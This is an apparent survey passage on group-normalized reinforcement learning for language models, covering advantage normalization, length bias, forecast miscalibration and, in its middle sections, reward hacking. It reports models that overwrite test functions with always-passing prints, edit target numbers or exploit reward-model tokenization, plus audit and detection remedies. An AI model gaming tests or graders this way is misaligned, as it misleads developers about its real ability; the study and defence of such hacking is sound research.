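Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other such function, to the success rate itself. They add that if a model can learn to solve every prompt, all these objectives have the same optimum. If it can't, they think the practical effect is hard to predict.

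### Small groups weaken the effect

Real groups often contain only 8 or 16 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for a group of G responses of which k pass:

update = σ × (average gradient of the passes − average gradient of the failures)

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here "gradient" means the gradient of a response's log-probability, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The passes make up k/G of the group, and each has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ. Since (k/G)(1 − k/G) = σ², multiplying the two gives σ²/σ = σ. The same calculation for the failures gives −σ. Without the division by σ, the products would be σ² and −σ².

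For an even split, σ is 0.5, and for one pass in eight it is 0.33. Dividing by σ reduces the ratio of the even split's factor to the other group's from 2.3 to 1.5. Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the update, but that holds only in their one-parameter example. In a language model, the update's size also depends on the size of the difference between the two average gradients, which varies from group to group.

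Averaging over random groups gives the large-group update multiplied by roughly

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

This correction is inaccurate for very hard or easy prompts, where many groups are unanimous. With G = 8 and p = 0.05, it gives 0.67, while the exact factor is 0.54. The exact sum gives these weights on a small gain in success rate:

| Success rate | Leave-one-out, no division | Divided, G = 8 | Divided, G = 64 | Divided, very large group |
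|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10 |

As the success rate approaches zero, the weight approaches √(G − 1), which is the advantage of a response that is the only success in its group of G. With groups of eight, the weight never exceeds 2.65. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate, compared with 5 times in the large-group limit.

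Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update strength without the division and, if groups were very large, 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

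In that simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each of the 6,000 prompts had its own parameter, so improving on one never made another worse, and the simulation measures only how fast prompts improve, not how a real model trades them off. The spread never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, which would speed up training at the same learning rate even if the relative weighting of the prompts didn't change.

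### Dividing by the mean

MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides by the group's mean reward instead. If one response in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of 8 and the failures get zero. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the same update as the average gradient of the successful responses, with no update if none succeed.

In a large group, the average update is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. A small gain has a weight of 2 at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. With groups of eight, these weights are 2.0, 5.7 and 7.7. Unlike GRPO, MaxRL gives no extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves:

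| Change in success rate | Gain in p | Gain in 2 arcsin √p | Gain in log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 0.02 | 0.148 | 1.099 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 97% to 99% | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.020 |

The logarithm also has a connection with repeated attempts. It expands as

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The first term is the success rate minus 1, so *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximizing likelihood. Each later term contains (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k attempts all fail, so it rewards solving the prompt at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. A group of G responses gives an unbiased update for the first G terms.

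*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats likelihood as the natural objective for pass/fail tasks. Davis and Recht disagree, because log p corresponds to an ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate only when a prompt has a single correct answer. Most reasoning problems have many acceptable solutions, so the name "maximum likelihood" is a weak reason to choose this objective. A better reason would be wanting the model to solve hard prompts at least occasionally. The MaxRL paper reports that performance scales up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO's with extra samples at test time, which is the kind of gain an objective built from pass@k should produce.

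### Dr. GRPO and the separate problem of length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a "difficulty bias". It is a bias if the goal is to maximize the average success rate, but a developer might want hard prompts to count more. The paper's method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the spread, which makes the average success rate the objective again.

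Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, which is unrelated to the spread. Dividing by length gives each token in a short response more weight than a token in a long one. Training with this division therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so long wrong answers become more common relative to short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly, so they become more common relative to long ones.

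This length bias can change which responses training favours even on a single prompt, because the divisor is the length of each sampled response. Liu and colleagues replace it with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH problems with pass/fail rewards, responses at first grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as rewards rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers. This result suggests that part of the growth came from GRPO's averaging over response length, although some developers had read it as a sign that models were learning to reason at length.

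The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The argument about token weights makes the length division the more likely cause, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds some support. In that paper, fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone, as expected if weak penalties on long failures were responsible.

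Switching from GRPO to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO for language models, and all five divided by response length even though PPO's published objective does not. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. That score also depends on the rest of their training setup, including the starting model, the problems and the prompt format.

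### The case for an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. A larger gradient step is safe where curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters move.

For example, if a prompt's success rate p depends on a single adjustable logit θ, then p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is p(1 − p), and the curvature is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which never exceeds the gradient in size. When the model almost always fails or almost always passes, both are tiny, and ordinary training takes needlessly small steps.

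Ge and colleagues prove a similar limit for a simplified language model. At the current parameters, the curvature is at most proportional to the reward variance, p(1 − p). Over a small region around them, the limit is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is the quantity GRPO divides by. The regional limit seems the better guide to what to divide by, because a step can take the model to a point where the curvature is higher.

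They then compare how quickly the gradients are guaranteed to shrink with and without the division. Dividing gives a better guarantee if the average standard deviation across prompts and training steps is below 0.4, which corresponds to a success rate below 20% or above 80% if all prompts are alike. Both guarantees are worst-case limits, so a better guarantee does not prove that training is faster.

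The comparison also assumes that each prompt has one correct answer and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. The second assumption excludes competition between prompts, which is when the changed objective matters most. Without competition, the weights affect only how fast performance on each prompt improves. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

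For that case they propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but selects each prompt with probability proportional to its spread. A prompt with spread σ then contributes σ × ∇p/σ = ∇p on average, so training again follows the gradient of the average success rate. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any rule for selecting prompts changes the objective in the same way as weighting them does. A developer who removes the division but still favours prompts of medium difficulty is therefore not maximizing the average success rate either.

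Ge and colleagues tested three versions on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One divided by each group's spread, one divided by the whole batch's spread, and one did not divide. The batch version is a useful control because it changes the overall step size without reweighting prompts. All three performed similarly for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by each group's spread had raised training accuracy above that of the version without division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close.

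Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. On a training set the model could already mostly solve, the three versions' final results differed by no more than repeat runs did. On harder problems, dividing by each group's spread again did best, but the test on new problems used only one run. Ge and colleagues conclude that the division helps while the unsolved prompts differ in difficulty, but helps little once only a few similar ones remain.

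*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) found little difference among several variants at a smaller scale. Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps, with groups of eight and two runs per variant. The variants included Dr. GRPO, MaxRL, GRPO with only the length division removed, and a version without a group baseline. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO's two runs scored 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO.

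These results make a very large early effect unlikely in this setting, but two runs per variant are too few to rank the methods reliably. Hou also stopped at 80 steps, before any gap appeared in Ge and colleagues' runs. The two studies used different models and batch sizes, but their results are compatible.

### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

In every pass/fail example so far, dividing by the spread has left the best policy on a single prompt unchanged. This no longer holds when luck affects the whole group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, such as experimental results. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a model maximizes its average reward by reporting the true probability.

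Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group forecasts 70% while the other half forecasts 80%. The same outcome determines every reward in the group.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage of the 80% forecast, mean subtracted | Advantage of the 80% forecast, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.067 | +1 |
| It does not happen | 30% | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.014 | +0.4 |

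The bolder 80% forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't. Subtracting the mean preserves this difference, so training correctly discourages the 80% forecast. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal in size, and since the event usually happens, training then favours the bolder forecast. By the same calculation, it next favours 90% over 80%.

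With more than two forecasts in a group, the distortion is less extreme but has the same cause. The typical spread of rewards is σ₁ when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't. If the forecasts cover the whole range evenly, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does little harm. Once most forecasts are above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it. The forecasts then become bolder, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ further.

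Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true probability. Their toy model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. After training with GRPO, it forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. The rewards came from real experiments using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the test used genes not seen in training. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event occurred. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

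| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

The second row shows that the division caused the miscalibration, because removing only the division restored calibration. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiments, the other three methods used the checkpoint with their best validation reward. GRPO used the same checkpoint, although its own validation reward had started to fall earlier. Its error of 0.292 therefore reflects training past that point and probably overstates the error of a run stopped before the fall.

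Bereket and Leskovec also calculated advantages for the Brier score, a reward based on the squared error of the forecast, and found a similar bias toward overconfidence. Ge and colleagues' defence of the division as an adaptive step size does not apply to these tasks, because it assumes that the same response to a question always earns the same reward. When the outcome is random, the division makes the step larger after one outcome than after the other, and this changes the forecast that training favours.

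## How group comparisons reinforce or miss reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose a model is learning to solve programming problems, and the grader runs whatever test function it finds in the model's file. A response can then pass without solving the problem by defining a test function that prints a success message and checks nothing. With a group baseline, how strongly training reinforces this response depends on how many other answers to the same prompt also pass.

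### The life of an exploit

Take groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, on a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly. With GRPO's division by the group's spread, the advantages are:

| Responses using the exploit | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure | Sum of the exploits' advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
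| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left | 0 |

When only one response in a group of eight uses the exploit, it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. As more responses use the exploit, each gets a smaller advantage, but their total advantage grows until half the group uses it, then shrinks. When seven use it, each gets a small positive advantage, and the one honest response gets −2.65. When all eight use it, the group produces no update.

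This comparison then does nothing to remove the exploit. If the model makes an honest attempt and fails, that attempt again gets an advantage of −2.65. If the attempt succeeds, it earns the same reward as the seven exploits, so every advantage is still zero.

### When honest attempts also succeed

Training reinforces the exploit less on easier problems. Suppose the exploit always passes, the model uses it 10% of the time, and honest attempts pass with probability q. Before any division by the spread of rewards, the exploit's average advantage is 0.9 × (1 − q). That is 0.9 if honest attempts always fail, 0.09 if nine in ten pass, and zero if they all pass.

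Within a group, an honest solution never gets a higher advantage than a hack that also passes. In a group with one hack, four honest solutions and three failed attempts, all five passing responses get an advantage of +0.77 and the failures get −1.29. The hack does better than honest attempts on average only because it never fails, while some of them do.

An exploit should therefore spread fastest where honest reward is scarce. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and let them overwrite the test function. From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they wrote real checks that their own solutions failed. After about 10 steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, which seldom worked. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting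 the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in all five repeat runs with each model.

On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer problems, did return to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and lower limits brought hacking back sooner.

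Once a model has learned to reward hack, it also does so on problems where it doesn't need to. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in a similar LeetCode environment. Late in a run with no countermeasures, 98% of responses defined their own tests. About 37% contained a correct solution, and all of these also defined their own tests. A correct solution earns the same reward with or without these tests, so the group comparison doesn't penalize including them.

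### How a small bonus becomes the whole signal

When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the spread of rewards can turn a tiny bonus into a full-sized advantage, so an exploit can be reinforced even if it earns little reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, studied this with language-model agents, mostly in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. The agents received 10 for a success, 0 for a failure, and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next.

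Let Φₜ, between 0 and 1, be the accuracy of the prediction at step t. The bonus at that step was

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus is at most 0.1, which looks harmless next to a reward of 10. But consider a group in which every attempt fails. Write C for the task reward they all share and sᵢ for the sum of the changes in Φ during attempt i. The return is then Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, and the normalized advantage is

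Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − average of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − average of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The coefficient λ cancels, so making the bonus ten times smaller leaves the update unchanged as long as the bonus still accounts for most of the variation in the group. This condition can fail because the agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions.

Wang's software made the effect stronger by normalizing individual steps. It pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts, and each step had its own bonus. The same cancellation applies to these steps. Limiting an episode's total bonus does not prevent this, because the bonuses can vary from step to step while their sum stays small. A larger pool also allows larger advantages. The maximum normalized advantage is 1.5 with four values and about 14 with 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed.

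An agent can earn the bonus by staying in familiar situations, where the next observation is easy to predict. It then completes fewer tasks, so there are more groups in which every attempt fails, and the bonus determines more of the training. In the collapsed ALFWorld runs, prediction accuracy reached 100%, episodes ran to the 50-step limit and success fell to zero. The title refers to the old puzzle of why an agent that minimizes surprise would not simply stay in a dark room.

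Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and final success was 0–1% with all three. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the usual division without any safeguard collapsed, across three sizes of Qwen3 model and several group sizes. In a separate synthetic environment, where success was already close to its minimum, training stalled instead.

The next table compares versions of the ALFWorld experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model.

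| Bonus | Division by the spread | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Yes | 1.0% |
| Prediction | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 52.6% |
| Prediction | Yes, but with all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random, with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% |

Removing only the division restored normal performance, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. Agents without the bonus did equally well, so the bonus did not help. The random bonus also hurt performance a lot but did not cause a collapse, presumably because the agents could not learn to earn it. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but noise that small cannot explain a fall from about 50% to 1%.

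The timing of the repair matters. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after a run had collapsed, the success rate stayed at zero in all 11 later evaluations. By then the agents no longer completed any tasks, so training had no successes to reinforce.

### Filtering groups by the wrong score

Dynamic sampling, the DAPO procedure that discards unanimous groups, can prevent this problem by removing groups in which every attempt fails. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows that this works only if the filter checks whether the task succeeded. A widely used implementation lets developers filter on other scores, including the full training reward with its bonuses and penalties.

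Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with the reward

r = outcome − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is in characters. Among wrong answers, the shortest scores highest. Five wrong answers of different lengths have different rewards, so a filter based on r keeps the group. The division then produces what Yu calls "phantom advantages", which are large differences between answers that all failed. In Yu's example, the rewards in such a group run from −0.30 to −0.05. The advantages reach about ±1.4 with the division and only ±0.12 without it, compared with about ±0.7 in an undivided group that contains both right and wrong answers.

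| Groups whose advantages are set to zero | Final accuracy, with division | Final accuracy, without division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Groups with no spread in the full reward | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Groups with the same outcome throughout | 75.4% | 73.8% |

The model started at about 71.5%. The results with division are averages of four runs, and those without it are single runs. In the collapsed runs, final responses were roughly 3 to 18 tokens long.

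These experiments kept the filtered groups in the batch with zero advantages. Yu also ran the actual DAPO software, which replaces filtered groups with new ones, and changed only the filter setting. Accuracy ended at 16.0% when the filter used the full reward and 76.3% when it used correctness. The full-reward filter kept so many groups that the software never needed extra responses in 40 steps, whereas with the correctness filter it needed them in 29 of the 40. DAPO's published recipe filters by correctness, so the risk comes from changing that setting after adding a bonus or penalty.

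Bonuses for the longest wrong answers, or for wrong answers in the right format, did not cause this damage. In Yu's single runs of 40 steps with these bonuses, accuracy ended between 73.6% and 76.9% under every filter. Yu suggests that shortening is worse because it removes the answer itself, while padding and formatting leave it in place. Task difficulty also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of the problems had at most one all-wrong group in 32, which left little for the division to amplify.

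### Why a larger penalty may not help

Li and colleagues show why heavily penalizing hacks can fail when a developer detects only some of them. They consider an easy-to-run test that the model can exploit and a stronger test that is too resource-intensive to run on every response, so the developer audits only some of the responses that pass the first test.

Suppose the audit catches one response in a group of K and gives it a hugely negative reward R. The other rewards are negligible by comparison, so the group mean is about R/K. The caught response lies (K − 1)|R|/K below the mean, and each of the others lies |R|/K above it. The standard deviation is about |R|/√K. Dividing by it cancels |R|:

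caught response: −(K − 1)/√K

every other response: +1/√K

For a group of eight, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35. Li and colleagues divide by K − 1 when computing the standard deviation; dividing by K gives −2.65 and +0.38, the same values as for a single success among seven failures but with the signs reversed. The caught response's advantage cannot fall below the negative limit, however large the penalty. At these limits, every other response has a positive advantage, including the hacks that the audit missed.

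Their example comes from Countdown-Code, arithmetic puzzles that the model can pass by changing the target number in its own file. A passing response receives a reward of 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. The audit checks a random 28% of passing responses, and a standard statistical correction enlarges the penalty to make up for the hacks the audit misses, so a caught hack receives a reward of −5.94. If a group contains four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack, the caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, and the failures get +0.17 each.

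The net effect on hacking is the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by eight. It is +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 if the audit catches all four hacks and gives each a reward of −0.8. With the random audit it averages +0.016, so the enlarged penalties only cancel the reinforcement. If advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, the random audit and the full one have the same average effect, −0.25. Training results fit this analysis. In single runs with random audits, 19.1% of responses late in training were hacks with that division and 0.8% without it.

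### Auditing where the exploit gains most

As part of their remedy, Li and colleagues propose giving a caught hack a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for an ordinary failure. This is as far below b as a is above it. When all the passing responses in a group are hacks and the audit catches them all, the penalty reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If caught hacks received b in that case, all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

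The second part is to audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses, because an uncaught hack gets the largest advantage there. In a group of 16, a lone passing response has an advantage of 3.75, while each of twelve passing responses has only 0.56. In the first five steps, 55–63% of the responses checked in audits of low-pass groups were hacks, compared with 44–46% in audits of randomly chosen groups.

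Li and colleagues tested this on LeetCode, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B that hacked in about a quarter of its responses. A passing response earned a = 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned b = 0.5, so 2b − a was −2.5.

| Responses audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third of passes, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
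| A third of passes, in random whole groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third of passes, fewest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |

The ranges cover three runs, and the other figures come from single runs. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either kind of random audit, because the audit budget was a share of the passing responses and shrank as hacking disappeared. The budget still had to be large enough. When a tenth of the passing responses were audited instead of a third, more than 40% of late responses were hacks in both runs.

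When caught hacks received the ordinary failure reward, even auditing every passing response did not reliably stop the model from defining its own tests. In three such runs, 43%, 2% and 15% of late responses still did so. Attempting the hack did not change the reward under that rule, since a wrong solution earned 0.5 and a correct one 3.5 either way. When caught hacks instead received −2.5, an attempt lowered the reward whenever the solution was wrong, and attempts fell to 0.12% or less.

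On Countdown-Code, removing the division also made random audits effective against hacking, but the resulting models' accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the fewest-pass rule. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the updates. The fewest-pass rule gave about the same accuracy as auditing everything, with 28% as many checks.

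Both parts of the remedy depend on contrast within the group. If all eight responses use the exploit and the audit catches all eight, they receive the same penalty and every advantage is still zero. If the audit catches only some, training favours the hacks it missed. A fixed threshold in the baseline, as in CoRPO, could give all eight negative advantages. Li and colleagues began their experiments when most responses were not yet hacks, so their results do not show whether audits can reverse hacking once every response does it.

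### Adjusting rewards before normalization

Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, uses the model's internal activity to detect hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut, then averaged the differences in the model's activations to get a "shortcut direction". They score each response by how far its activations point in that direction. Wu and Tang write that these activations come from the prompt's last token, but those would be identical for every response to the prompt, so the method presumably uses activations from the response. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking response 97% of the time.

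For responses with above-average scores in their group, the more effective version of the method multiplies the reward by

1 − α × logistic(z)

where z is the score's distance above the group average, in standard deviations. The algorithm then computes the group mean and spread from the adjusted rewards, so a penalized hack no longer raises the baseline for honest responses.

With α = 1, a hack's reward shrinks but stays positive, and it can still exceed the reward for an honest failure. With α = 2, the hack's reward becomes negative, which probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a caught hack must earn less than an ordinary failure.

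| Model | Hack rate, no remedy | Hack rate, α = 2 | Problems solved, no remedy | Problems solved, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model could edit the test function and problem-solving when it could not. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems after training with the tests always locked, so the remedy recovered most of the lost ability. A simpler penalty based on another language model's judgment reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate to 31.6%.

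The remaining hacks may persist partly because the penalty depends on the group average. When most of a group is hacking, hacks with below-average shortcut scores escape the penalty and gain from the penalties on the others.

### Weighting responses by the reliability of their rewards

A developer without a hack detector may still have a second score for each response besides the reward. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward as less reliable the further it exceeds the second score, and reduces the influence of less reliable rewards on the group's baseline.

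Reducing only the suspicious response's own advantage is not enough. Suppose seven responses earn 0, one suspicious response earns 1, and its reliability weight is 0.1:

| Method | Advantage of the suspicious response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Multiply by the weight after normalizing | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Use the weights in the mean and spread, then multiply | +0.84 | −0.12 |
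| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.1 | at most 0.014 below zero |

In the second row, the seven other responses are still penalized for scoring below a reward that the developer doesn't trust. STAR-GRPO uses the weights when it estimates the group's centre, limits the effect of extreme rewards, and caps the size of each advantage at the response's weight. It also shrinks the whole group's update when the average reliability is low. Relative weights alone could not shrink the update this way, because eight equally unreliable rewards would all have the same relative weight.

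Tian and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each response against a list of criteria, and this grade was the training reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the second score without seeing the criteria. Most scores lie between 0 and 1. The weight began to fall when the reward exceeded the second score by about 0.16, and it was about 0.07 at a gap of 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, judged the final responses.

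STAR-GRPO raised the independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317, while the training grader's score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549. The share of criteria credited by the training grader but not by the independent judge fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. The method therefore reduced exploitation of the grader, but most of the disagreement remained.

In their other experiment, ordinary training taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to produce token sequences that a reward model scored highly only because the two models had different vocabularies. This faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses grew to the maximum length. With STAR-GRPO, the score for the properly decoded text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But STAR-GRPO also used that corrected score as its reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reliability weights.

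### Discounting advantages that could easily change sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that needs only the reward model itself. They study learned reward models, which predict human preferences from examples and make mistakes on unfamiliar responses. The most harmful mistakes give an advantage the wrong sign, so training reinforces a response it should discourage.

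Such a reward model usually ends by turning a list of features h into a score through a set of weights w. With the group mean as the baseline and no division by the spread, response j has the advantage

Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − average h)

The smallest change in w that could flip its sign has size

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − average h‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of the error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses have an advantage of +0.6, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group average. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to +0.4 and the second becomes −0.4. Training therefore discourages a response that earns a modest advantage by being very unusual. Ono and colleagues set ε so that the advantages of a chosen fraction of the batch change sign. For the smallest model,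 that fraction was 40%.

The experiments tested the method on summarization and instruction following. A larger model served as a proxy for true human preferences and was used to measure how often each response beat a human-written one.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Group mean only | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
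| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, ordinary training left both models worse than they started, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gain was largest with the smallest model, which had the least accurate reward model. SignCert-PO did not help on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where another method that retrains the reward model reached 78.3%. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the method still needs a sufficient penalty.

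SignCert-PO targets uncertain rewards, so it is less useful against exploits like the fake test function. When a reward model consistently scores an exploit far above honest answers, the sign of the exploit's advantage is hard to flip, and SignCert-PO leaves most of that advantage in place.

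## Multi-agent baselines: the team's result had one agent acted differently

When several agents work on a task together, they usually share one reward, so each agent's advantage also depends on what its teammates did. Suppose a solver gets 60% of problems right while a commenter adds remarks that never affect the answer. With the team's average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, both agents get +0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure. Training therefore reinforces the commenter's remarks in 60% of episodes. Researchers call this free-riding, because the commenter gets credit for the solver's work.

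The remarks have an average advantage of zero, since 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A shared reward with a valid baseline gives each agent the correct average update for the team's objective, but the commenter's probabilities drift at random with the solver's results. If the solver is improving and the baseline is a running average that lags behind, most advantages are positive, and the commenter becomes steadily more likely to repeat whatever it already does.

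The noise grows with the size of the team. Suppose 100 agents each choose between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, with even odds, and the team reward is the sum. One agent's choice changes the reward by 1, while the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need about 200 trials of each action for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio that gets worse as the team grows.

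### Difference rewards and the default action

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy, the difference reward, subtracts what the team would have earned if one agent had taken a fixed default action:

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here s is the state, u is the list of all the agents' actions, u₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. In the 100-agent example, if the default is the bad action, the contributions of the other 99 agents cancel, so the agent's credit is exactly 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one.

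Tumer and Wolpert called this quantity the "Wonderful Life Utility". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains the name by noting that, with zero as the default, the difference resembles the change in the team's result if the agent "had never existed".

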